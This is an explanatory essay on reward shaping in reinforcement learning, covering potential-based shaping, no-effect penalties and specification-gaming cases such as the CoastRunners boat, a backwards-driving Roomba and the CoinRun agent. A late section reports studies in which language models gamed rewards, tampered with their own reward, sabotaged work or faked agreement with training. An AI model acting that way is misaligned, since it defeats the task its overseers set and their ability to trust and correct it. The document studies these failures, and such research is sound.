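Jenner and colleagues also give a test that doesn't require searching for a potential. It compares the discounted total of the added reward along two paths of two steps each, with the same start and end states. A potential-based reward gives both paths the same total, because the total depends only on those two states. If the totals differ, no potential can produce the added reward.

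More changes to the reward are harmless if they only have to preserve the best policies of a single known task. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterise the full set of these changes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

### The no-effect penalty is not potential-based

Suppose that some potential did produce the no-effect penalty in the maze. An agent that steps from s to a neighbouring square s′ and back would receive

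γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[γΦ(s) − Φ(s′)] = (γ² − 1)Φ(s)

Both steps change the state, so the penalty for each is 0. Since γ is below 1, Φ(s) must then be 0. A push against the wall in s therefore earns γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, but the penalty requires −c, so no potential can reproduce the penalty.

Comparing two-step paths gives the same answer. Pushing twice in s and moving to the neighbour and back both start and end in s, but the pushes incur a total penalty of c(1 + γ) and the trip incurs none. This argument also works without discounting, where any potential would give both paths a total added reward of 0.

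The penalty still left the best policy unchanged in the maze, but the proof relied on four conditions. One of these conditions fails on the narrow ledge and on the slippery floor, and there the penalty did change which policy was best. The converse theorem is about designers who cannot count on such conditions.

### The same gaps as before

A potential cannot simply replace the penalty, because Φ(s) is subtracted for every action taken in s, not only for a push. For a push to add a reward of −0.1 with γ = 0.99, the potential of the square must satisfy (0.99 − 1)Φ(s) = −0.1, so Φ(s) = 10. Moving to a neighbouring square then also adds −0.1 if that square's potential is 10, and adds −10 if its potential is 0.

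In either case, the Q-values of all the actions in s fall by 10. The best move goes from 0.9135 to −9.0865 and the push from 0.9044 to −9.0956, so the difference is still 0.0091. The notes *Reward Shaping* state the general result that shaping leaves the advantage function unchanged. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state value, which is the negative of the action gap.

A no-effect penalty of 0.1 widened that gap about twelvefold. A potential on states cannot widen it, because a potential that treated the push differently from the other actions would not depend on the state alone. With such a potential, the network must still estimate both values to within 0.0046 to be sure of ranking them correctly.

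The potential can change how hard it is for the network to detect the tiny gap between the best move and the push, even though the gap stays the same size. A poor potential such as Φ = 10 can make the gap harder to detect, because an error of 0.0046 is then only 0.05% of the values the network has to learn, compared with 0.5% in the unshaped maze. A very good potential such as Φ = V can make it easier, because the values to learn become 0 for the best move and −0.0091 for the push, and the network no longer has to represent the large value that all actions share.

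### What the agent tries first

Potential-based rewards mainly affect what the agent does before its estimates are accurate. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that simply changing the agent's starting estimates has a similar effect. It compared two Q-learning agents that store their estimates in tables. One receives potential-based rewards, while the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. If both go through the same experiences, each update changes both tables by the same amount.

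The first push against a wall shows why. Suppose the shaped agent's entries all start at 0. Its target for the push is γΦ(s) − Φ(s), so the target minus the entry is also γΦ(s) − Φ(s). The other agent's entry starts at Φ(s) and its target is γΦ(s), which gives the same difference. Wiewiora extends this to all later updates by induction.

The two tables then always differ by Φ(s) in each state, for every action. An agent that chooses by comparing actions within a state, as ε-greedy does, will therefore behave identically with either table. Wiewiora concluded that, for a task with a manageable number of states, one should initialize the table with the potential and leave the reward unchanged.

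The equivalence also shows how a badly chosen potential can slow learning, by acting like a Q-table whose starting values are too low. Pushes against walls are a good example. Let d be the number of moves to the exit, and suppose the Q-table starts at 0. The table below gives the first target for each action under two potentials that both rise towards the exit.

| First time the agent tries | Φ = −d/10 | Φ = 1 − d/20 |
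|---|---|---|
| A step towards the exit, ten moves away | 0.109 | 0.045 |
| A push against the wall, ten moves away | 0.010 | −0.005 |
| A step backwards, ten moves away | −0.089 | −0.055 |
| The exit, from the square beside it | 1.100 | 0.050 |

With the first potential, which is minus the distance, a push against the wall earns a small positive reward. If the agent pushes before trying anything else, the entry for the push rises above 0 and becomes the highest in the state. The agent then keeps pushing, and each push raises the entry a little further, until the agent has found something better often enough through random exploration. So this potential can teach the agent to push against walls early in training, even though it is guaranteed not to change the best policy.

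The second potential avoids this because only steps towards the exit have a positive target, and reaching the exit still earns some reward. Müller and Kudenko derive the conditions for this from the task's reward, the potential and the starting Q-values. With a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere and Q-values that all start at 0, the potential should lie between 0 and 1.

They also tested how much the starting Q-values matter with the best possible potential, Φ = V. On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but with starting values of 1 or −1 it did not converge within 100,000 steps. Every added reward was 0 for a best action and negative for the others. An agent that started at 1 had to lower its estimates for all the actions repeatedly before the best one stood out. When the values started at −1, almost any action looked good once the agent had tried it,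 so it kept repeating early mistakes.

A DQN has no table to fill in, and setting its weights so that its initial output equals Φ in every state would itself require training. Müller and Kudenko instead shift the potential by a constant to suit the network's initial values, but this brings back the problem at terminal states, where the potential must stay at 0. Wiewiora's proof does not cover networks, and he left continuous states for later research. Even with a table, the equivalence fails when the potential changes over time, although the best policies remain the same.

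### Advice about actions

Advice such as "go right or down" or "don't push against walls" concerns actions, so it is awkward to express as a potential on states. A potential can also depend on the action. The added reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and the shaped Q-value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the values of different actions in the same state shift by different amounts. An agent that takes the action with the highest shaped value may therefore choose wrongly. It has to add Φ(s, a) back to each value before comparing them, which also restores the original gaps between the values.

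Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to spare the designer from having to find such a potential. The designer writes any advice as a reward A(s, a), and the agent learns Φ(s, a) as a second set of Q-values for a task whose reward is −A. Once these values converge, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) plus the expected value of γΦ(s′, a′). So γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average, and the agent receives the advice as a difference of potentials.

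Their first test was a simplified bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner and γ = 0.99. The advice was a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Adding this advice directly to the reward made the agent worse during training, because it learned that it could keep collecting the bonus without going to the goal. If a move against the edge leaves the agent in place, as in the maze, the best way to collect the bonus is to stand at the right-hand edge and keep moving right. This earns a discounted return of 100, whereas the shortest route to the goal earns about 32, even with a reward of 1 at the end. A no-effect penalty of 1 would cancel the bonus for moving against the edge, but alternating between right and left would still earn about 50.

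With the learned potential, the agent reached the goal and learned faster than an agent without advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested a cart that balances a pole, with a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans. Adding the bonus directly did less damage there, because the aim of the task is to keep going for as long as possible. But they point out that an agent that kept the pole perfectly upright would earn no bonus, so the best policy for the original task is no longer the best with the bonus added.

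Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that the shaped Q-values differ from the original ones by the potential's initial value, so the agent could ignore the correction if Φ started at 0. In fact they differ by the potential's current value, and the initial value is right only for the first state and action the agent visits. A simpler sign of the error is that, once Φ has settled, the added reward equals the advice on average, so the agent is again maximising the task's reward plus the advice.

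The original experiments did not reveal the error because the advice in them was helpful. Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid and advice that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The agent failed to learn the best policy, even with more random exploration. Adding the current value of Φ back when choosing actions fixed this, but then good advice made learning slower than no advice. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the correction the agent adds is larger than the potential it was rewarded with earlier, which discourages the recommended actions.

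Their own method leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task's reward and Φ from the negated advice, and takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. In the small grid, the agent found the best policy despite bad advice, and in the larger grid and the pole task, good advice made it learn faster. The designer still has to choose the number of episodes. In the small grid, the best settings tried removed bad advice within 5 episodes and good advice within 50, but a designer may not know which kind they have.

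A no-effect penalty could serve as the advice in this scheme. It would steer the agent away from walls early in training, and the final policy would depend only on the task's reward. But the wider gap between action values would disappear along with the weight, so by the end of training the network would again have to distinguish a value of 0.9135 from one of 0.9044.

### Potentials in deep reinforcement learning

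Most of these experiments used small grids, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two ways of adding rewards on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The researchers used PPO, which trains a policy directly. The basic reward covered speed, turning and smooth movement. Three further terms favoured an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. One version used these terms to reward the robot at every step for good posture, while the other used them as potentials, so the robot earned reward from them only for improving its posture.

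The potential-based version learned only slightly faster. Its results varied much less across ten training runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct version and 2.025 for the basic reward alone. It was also less sensitive to the weights of the added terms, which Jeon and colleagues varied from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. At high weights, the direct version led the robot to maintain its posture at the expense of running. This effect was strongest with the term that favoured an upright body, because a running torso naturally sways. The direct height term similarly kept the robot close to its target height. The robot's average height was 0.596 metres with direct rewards, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 metres with potentials.

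Jeon and colleagues had to give up the exact guarantee to get these results. With the discount factor in the formula, training was unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent went on discounting by 0.99. Part of the reason is that a discounted difference can have the wrong sign. In a state with a potential of 10, any improvement smaller than about 0.1 earns a negative reward. Dropping the factor fixes the sign, and the price is easy to calculate:

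Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The expression in brackets is proper potential-based shaping. The remaining term directly rewards the agent for being in a state with a high potential, so the incentive that potentials were supposed to remove is still there, though in this case at only 1% of its full size.

Reward clipping breaks the cancellation more severely. Suppose a game character climbs three ledges one at a time, earning a shaping reward of 1 for each, and then jumps back down for −3. If a DQN clips every reward to the range −1 to 1, the jump gives −1 instead, so each round trip gains 2 and the agent can collect reward by repeating it, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. To prevent this, the program has to clip the game's reward first and add the shaping reward afterwards.

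Choosing a potential by hand is harder for Atari than for a grid. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of the state value as the potential. It proves that the method converges when the values are stored in a table, and reports faster training on Atari games. The potential and the values then depend on each other. If training settles with Φ equal to the shaped state value V′, then V′ = V − V′, so V′ is half of V. Ten moves from the exit, the agent would estimate the state at 0.457 instead of 0.9135, and the push would still be worth 0.0091 less than the best move.

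*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in such methods the estimate shapes the rewards that train it. The paper suggests computing the potential from the slower target network, or updating it less often, but presents these as design ideas rather than proven remedies.

Other recent potentials come from outside the agent. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds them with a model trained on images and text, and keeps improving them throughout training. Such a model will sometimes misjudge how close a state is to the goal. A wrong potential can slow the agent's learning but does not change which policy is best, so the potential-based form is attractive when the quality of the guidance is uncertain. Rewards that a language model writes freely have no such protection. *When LLM Reward Design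 Fails* notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route is best.

*PGPO* (2026) adapts the idea for language-model agents that work through a task over many turns. When several attempts pass through the same state, it estimates the state's potential from how those attempts turned out. It then uses the change in potential from one turn to the next to assign credit for the result to individual turns. The potentials adjust the training signal directly instead of being added to the reward, so the 1999 theorem inspired the method but doesn't guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

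Where the guarantee applies, shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it can still affect what an agent learns in a limited time. *RECREG* (2026), on learning under safety rules, tested two kinds of potential-based shaping in a grid world. With automatically generated potentials, its own method became slightly less stable and settled on a suboptimal policy. A second learning method, QL-λ, did worse, with the agent falling back on the safest policy available, which earned no reward. The other kind, which *RECREG* calls cycle-based shaping, improved learning with both methods.

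## A boat race, a robot vacuum and two platform games: shaped rewards that misfired

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a boat in a video game that learned to go round in circles, as the bicycle had eighteen years earlier. The game, CoastRunners, is a race, and most people who play it try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not directly by making progress around the course, and OpenAI used the score as the reward. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

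The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle there, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still did well at the task as the reward defined it, scoring on average 20% higher than human players and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

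Because the targets reappear, the boat's reward depends on how many it hits per second, and circling three targets close together can earn more than following the whole course. If each target disappeared for good, the boat would have to keep moving along the course to find more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, argues that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. It concludes that nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the whole environment. The collection also includes StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields regenerate to earn the reward for damaging them again.

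A no-effect penalty would not have stopped the boat, because circling changes its position at every step. A penalty on every step could have worked if finishing ended the episode, but only if the penalty was larger than the average reward per step in the lagoon.

### A bumper only at the front

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended result. Victoria Krakovna also keeps a public list of cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which includes the boat and the bicycle. In another entry, a hobbyist who posts on Twitter as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum and wanted it to move around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because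 it has no bumpers at the back, so it could keep up its speed without collisions reducing its reward.

The robot vacuum story is a three-sentence anecdote that gives no algorithm, reward values or measurements, but it is the closest known parallel to a penalty for walking into walls. The hobbyist wanted to penalise collisions, but the program could only penalise a signal from the front bumper. The robot could reduce the penalty by avoiding obstacles or by hitting them with the side that had no sensor, and hitting them that way was apparently easier to learn.

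A no-effect penalty relies on a comparison between successive observations instead of a bumper. If the program compares positions, the robot gets the same penalty for backing into a wall as for driving into it forwards, because it stays where it is in both cases. If the program compares camera images, a robot that twists slightly while pressed against the wall avoids the penalty, because each image differs from the last.

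Krakovna's list includes another robot, which could turn left, turn right or go forward, and earned reward for staying on a track. Instead of following the track round a curve, it learned to alternate left and right turns on a straight section, which moved it slowly backwards. It kept moving without making progress, like the agent that paces between two squares to avoid a no-effect penalty.

Rewards based on screen changes can misfire in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played *Pokémon Red* and earned a reward whenever the screen differed enough from all the screens it had stored. The designer, Whidden, wanted the agent to explore, but after leaving the first room it stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and people kept producing new pictures. Raising the threshold for "new" solved the problem. The same flowers would disable a no-effect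 penalty that compares frames, as would a ticking clock. A threshold might solve that too, but one high enough to filter out a flower may also filter out a small change that matters, such as a key disappearing from the floor.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a DQN on a task deliberately built with a sensor that the agent could fool. A cleaning robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The sensor counts squares that do not look dirty, so covering a square raises the reading as much as cleaning it. The robot earns a reward when the reading rises. After 500 episodes, its final policy covered two of the dirty squares and delivered nothing to the bin.

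Osei also added a potential-based reward for getting closer to the dirt, or to the bin when the robot was carrying dirt. This could not prevent the gaming, because the underlying reward was the same for a clean square and a covered one.

Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still holding dirt when the episode ended. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads, but by Osei's own account it finished the run holding a third, which the penalty was meant to discourage. Training also drew half of every batch from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised one. The improvement therefore cannot be credited to the penalty alone, and the experiment used only one layout. Osei also had to know how the robot could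 exploit the reward before writing the penalty.

### Running right into an obstacle

In the Sonic the Hedgehog games, the player runs and jumps through levels that mostly lead from left to right. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark made from 58 of these levels using Gym Retro, software that turns old console games into practice environments. The agent's goal is to reach the end of the level. Its reward is proportional to the distance it moves to the right, and moving left gives a negative reward. An agent that reaches the end receives a total of 9,000, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for getting there quickly.

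The reward for distance looks much like potential-based shaping. A step that moves Sonic from horizontal position x to x′ earns a constant times x′ − x. Without discounting, the rewards for going left and coming back add up to 0, so Sonic cannot collect reward by running in circles as the bicycle did. The agent that gets furthest earns the highest total.

The agent discounts future rewards, however, and some levels require it to go back a long way. In Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, the player has to run right, then left, then right again by another path. Nichol and colleagues estimate that an average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to recover the reward lost by turning round. The agent acts about 15 times a second, so this takes 300 to 450 steps. It loses reward at the start of the detour and gains it back later, when it counts for less.

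Suppose Sonic is standing against an obstacle, with a reward of 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. The way round takes d steps left and d steps back, and then leads to open ground. Even if the open ground never ends, the detour is worth only

(2γᵈ − 1)/(1 − γ)

Pushing against the obstacle is worth 0, so the detour is better only if γᵈ is above one half. With γ = 0.99, which Nichol and colleagues used for one of their algorithms, d can be at most 68 steps, or about four and a half seconds of running to the left. If the detour is longer, the best policy is to stay at the obstacle, so more training will not help.

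The shaping theorem does not rule this out, because the distance reward omits γ and is not added to a reward that already defines the task. If the distance reward included γ and the potential were 0 at the end of each episode, only the bonus for finishing would determine which policy is best, and an agent that rarely finishes would rarely receive that bonus.

Nichol and colleagues instead trained their agents on increases in the furthest position reached during the episode. Sonic then loses no reward by going left, and gets none for coming back until he passes his previous furthest position. The table compares this reward with others on a detour of 150 steps each way, again assuming endless open ground beyond. The last column adds a no-effect penalty that compares positions.

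| What Sonic does at the obstacle | Right +1, left −1 | Right +1, left 0 | New furthest position only | Right +1, left −1, no-effect penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes right forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Steps left and back forever | −0.5 | 49.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Goes round | −55.7 | 22.1 | 4.9 | −55.7 |

Removing the penalty for going left repeats the mistake in the bicycle reward, and the agent gets the most reward by pacing in front of the obstacle. The no-effect penalty also leads to pacing, because the detour still loses far too much reward. Of the four rewards, only the one for reaching a new furthest position makes going round the obstacle the best choice.

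Nichol and colleagues report a sizable improvement from this change but give no figure. They also note that the new reward gives the agent no signal about when or how to go back. Another drawback, which they do not discuss, is that the same step to the right can earn a reward once and nothing the next time, and the agent cannot see why because the screen does not show the farthest point Sonic has reached in the episode.

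One of the agents used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. It averaged 2,749 points on the 11 test levels, compared with 7,438 for human players. In Hydrocity Zone, Act 1, it finished all three training runs with a score of 867.2, which meant it had got about a tenth of the way through the level. Rainbow agents that had first trained on the other levels also finished with 867.2. This suggests that they all stopped at the same obstacle.

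A simple script that ignored the screen scored 3,896 in that level. It ran right for 100 steps, jumping at random, and if its reward had not increased, it ran left for 70 steps before trying again. It also replayed its best attempts more and more often. It did worse than Rainbow on average over the test levels, so running back is not a general solution. But its success in Hydrocity suggests that removing the penalty for going left is not enough if the agent rarely goes left for long.

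### The coin at the end of the level

Sonic has only a few dozen levels, and agents struggled to apply what they learned in training to new levels, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The paper introduces Procgen, a set of games in which a program generates large numbers of levels. In one of them, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles.

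*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different kind of failure, in CoinRun. Collecting the coin earned 10 and ended the episode, and everything else earned 0. This unshaped reward matched what the researchers wanted the agent to do. They trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

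The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running right had always led to the coin, so pursuing either goal earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

The researchers also examined what the agent had learned instead. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on to the right each time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had apparently learned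 to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. A DQN has no separate actor, so it could not learn two different goals in quite this way, but it could still learn a wrong goal.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, as if it received a bonus for keys.

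The boat and the CoinRun agent both failed to do what their designers wanted, but the boat earned more reward than human players and the CoinRun agent earned little on the test levels. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to separate a gamed reward from a misgeneralised goal. By this test, Sonic's obstacle is a case of a gamed reward, because an agent that stays there may be earning as much discounted reward as it can. OpenAI could have fixed the boat's behaviour by changing its reward, whereas CoinRun's reward was already correct and the training levels were the problem.

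When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal with a method that kept learning on the test levels without reward information, and reports that its agent learned to go for the coin.

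A no-effect penalty might also teach the agent to avoid the wrong thing. Suppose every brick surface in the training mazes is solid. The program penalises the agent only when it fails to move, so the penalty is accurate, but during training the agent could avoid it equally well by avoiding walls or by avoiding bricks. In a new maze with an open doorway painted to look like brick, the agent might refuse to go through. It would lose reward by refusing, so this would be misgeneralisation rather than gaming.

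This is only a hypothesis, since none of these experiments used a no-effect penalty. An agent could learn to avoid the brick texture without one, because pushing against a wall wastes a step anyway. But the penalty widens the action gap between pushing and moving elsewhere, so it might strengthen the agent's tendency to avoid bricks. If so, the CoinRun results suggest including a few brick-patterned doorways in training.

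### Thirty people design a reward

The boat and vacuum cleaner examples do not show how often designers get a reward wrong. In a 2023 study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward. Each person had an hour to choose the reward, an algorithm and its settings.

The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent became thirsty with probability 0.1, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The goal was to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent was not hungry. The participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough for every available algorithm, but 97% of the participants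 shaped the reward anyway.

For 53% of them, the best policy under the chosen reward failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Failures were more common when the food and water were farther apart. With the two in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right policy, but only 47% did with the two in opposite corners. A designer who tested only neighbouring corners would often have missed the mistake.

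One participant chose these rewards:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1 |

The best policy under these rewards was to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water can earn 0.3 on most steps, but if it walks to the food, it risks becoming thirsty on the way. Each number looks reasonable by itself, since being hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty.

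Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the mistakes. A no-effect penalty can come from the same reasoning. The designer penalizes pushing against a wall because it looks bad, and may not consider how the penalties add up when the agent has to wait for a gate.

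A reward that works for one agent may also fail for another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 versions of the reward with tabular Q-learning and ranked them by how well the agent did at the real task during training. The rankings with discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). They also tried 107 of the participants' rewards with different algorithms. One reward led to a total score of 232,055 with DDQN, a version of DQN, but only 107 with A2C.

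Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and settled on one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward with values between −0.1 and 1, which scored 138,092 with DDQN, in favour of one with values up to 100, which scored 1,031. These results come from a single task without a no-effect penalty, but they are a reason to retest the size of a penalty after changing the algorithm or the discount factor.

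### Gaming in larger studies and in language models

Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, looked for gamed rewards on a larger scale, in 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments and five algorithms, including DQN and Rainbow. How often agents gamed the reward depended strongly on how closely it matched the real goal and how frequently it was given. Countermeasures reduced gaming by up to 54.6% in controlled tests but were harder to use in practice, partly because of false alarms. The counts come from automatic detectors, so they are only as reliable as the detectors' definition of gaming.

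*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* makes a similar argument about language models, that sparse rewards are harder to game because they give a model less to exploit. That is a reason not to add a penalty without a clear need, although a sparse reward may also teach the agent very little. CoinRun's reward was about as sparse as a reward can be, and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

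Gaming and misgeneralisation can also occur together, when a model learns to exploit its reward in training and then behaves similarly elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore tests language models after training, in eight settings, three of them programming tasks. It notes that models may often game tasks after training because they gamed rewards during training. The survey also cites experiments in which models that had learned to exploit rewards later sabotaged work or faked agreement with their training.

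It is unclear how easily this happens outside experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of gamed rewards in language models and calls their evidence positive but weak. In one, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in simple ways. The models then tampered with their own reward in fewer than 1% of cases in new environments, and retraining them not to game the simpler tasks did not eliminate the behaviour. But the series of tasks was artificial, and the other study relied on particular prompts, so neither shows how readily a model would do this in ordinary use.

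## Rooms where most actions are rejected: changing the learning rule instead of the reward

*I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* tests agents in a maze where most actions do nothing. The maze comes from MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. An agent needs only three actions to get around, which are turn left, turn right and go forward. The researchers made five copies of each, and the colour of the room determines which copies work. In a red room, for example, only actions 11, 12 and 13 have an effect. The environment rejects the other twelve, leaves the agent where it is and signals that the action was invalid. An episode ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 200 steps.

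A standard DQN reached the exit only about 20% of the time. It usually learned to cross one room but didn't learn which actions worked in the others, where it kept repeating rejected actions. The researchers changed what the network learns from the reward rather than adding a no-effect penalty, which would be the obvious remedy.

### Keeping rejected actions below valid ones

The error that a DQN's training reduces is called its loss. The researchers added a second loss that applies whenever the environment has rejected an action. For a rejected action a⁻ in state s, it is

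Q(s, a⁻) − min [Q(s, a) − m]

where the minimum is over the valid actions in s. Training reduces this amount until the rejected action's value is at least m below that of the worst valid action. The margin m was 0.1, because rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1.

In the simple maze, ten moves from the exit, the worst valid move is a step backwards, with a value of 0.8953. The new loss therefore pulls the value of a push against the wall down towards 0.7953, while the usual loss pulls it towards 0.9044. With the weights used in the experiments, 1 for the usual loss and 0.5 for the new one, the push's value settles at about 0.868 if the other values stay fixed. Its action gap is then 0.0455, five times the original but less than half the gap produced by a penalty of 0.1.

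To compute the loss, the program must know which other actions are valid, but the agent tries only one action at a time and may never see the same view again. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a classifier, to predict from the agent's view which actions the environment will accept. The classifier learns only from the action the agent took. Its predictions were poor at first, but the researchers report that this did not hurt the agent.

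With the new loss, the agent chose far fewer rejected actions and learned to find the exit. The same pattern appeared in a small text game with three rooms, seven objects and 46 commands, most of which the game rejects at any moment. The standard DQN solved this game in about half the runs and never found the reward in the others. But the paper compares its method only with a standard DQN, so it doesn't show whether subtracting 0.1 for each rejected action would have worked just as well.

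### Below even the worst valid action

The paper justifies the new loss by arguing that the best policy never takes a rejected action. That is true in its maze, but it doesn't fully justify the loss, which ranks rejected actions below every valid action, not just the best one. In the simple maze, a rejected push is better than a step backwards, so the network learns a false ranking. This does no harm there, since neither is the best move.

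On the ledge one square wide, the false ranking changes what the agent does. The only valid move is to step off, which is worth −1, while pushing against the wall forever is worth 0. The loss pulls the agent's estimate for the push towards −1.1. With the weights from the experiments, the estimate would settle at about −1.03, so the agent would step off.

The loss handles waiting better than a no-effect penalty does because it depends on the environment's rejection signal, not on a comparison of states. An agent can wait at a closed gate without any reduction in value, as long as the environment accepts waiting as an action. But a rejected action may change the state. The paper mentions cleaning robots that automatically make a U-turn at an obstacle. Driving at the obstacle might be the quickest way for such a robot to turn round, and the loss would train it not to.

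Actions 11 to 13 fail in four of the five kinds of room. Because the network uses shared weights for all of them, an agent may also learn to avoid these actions before it first enters a red room. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that something similar happens to agents that train a policy directly. Their example is a corridor that ends at a staircase. Every attempt to descend in the corridor fails, and each failure makes descending less likely. If the network represents the corridor and the staircase similarly, the probability of descending at the staircase falls exponentially before the agent gets there.

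The proof by Zabounidis and colleagues does not cover Q-learning, though a DQN shares weights in the same way. They trained the shared layers of their network to predict which actions are valid, so that it had to represent states where an action is valid differently from states where it is invalid. The correlation between the features for the two kinds of state fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. During training they also removed invalid actions from the agent's choices. When they later replaced the true list of valid actions with the network's predictions, the score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. In the coloured rooms, the classifier was a separate network, so what it learned about validity could not improve the DQN's features.

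*AutoREC* (2026) temporarily restricts which actions the agent can choose, but leaves the reward and the learning rule unchanged. Its agent, a version of DQN, designs electrical circuits step by step, and many of its actions are invalid and leave the circuit unchanged. Early in training, the agent may overestimate the value of such an action and choose it repeatedly. After a set number of repeats, the program allows only valid actions for the next choice, then lifts the restriction. Invalid actions stay in the replay buffer, so the network can still learn to recognise them.

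### Assuming the agent will do it again

For actions that leave the state unchanged, Bellemare and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent acts well afterwards. Their rule, the consistent Bellman operator, computes the target for an action a in state s as follows:

- r + γ max Q(s′, a′), if the next state s′ differs from s
- r + γ Q(s, a), if s′ is the same as s

The first line is ordinary Q-learning. The second assumes that if an agent finds itself in the same state, it will take the same action again.

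For a push against the wall, r is 0 and the state never changes, so the push's value must satisfy Q = γQ. Since γ is below 1, the only solution is 0. The value therefore falls from γV(s) = 0.9044 to 0, which is what an agent that pushes forever earns. The gap between the push and the best action grows from (1 − γ)V(s) to V(s), a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty.

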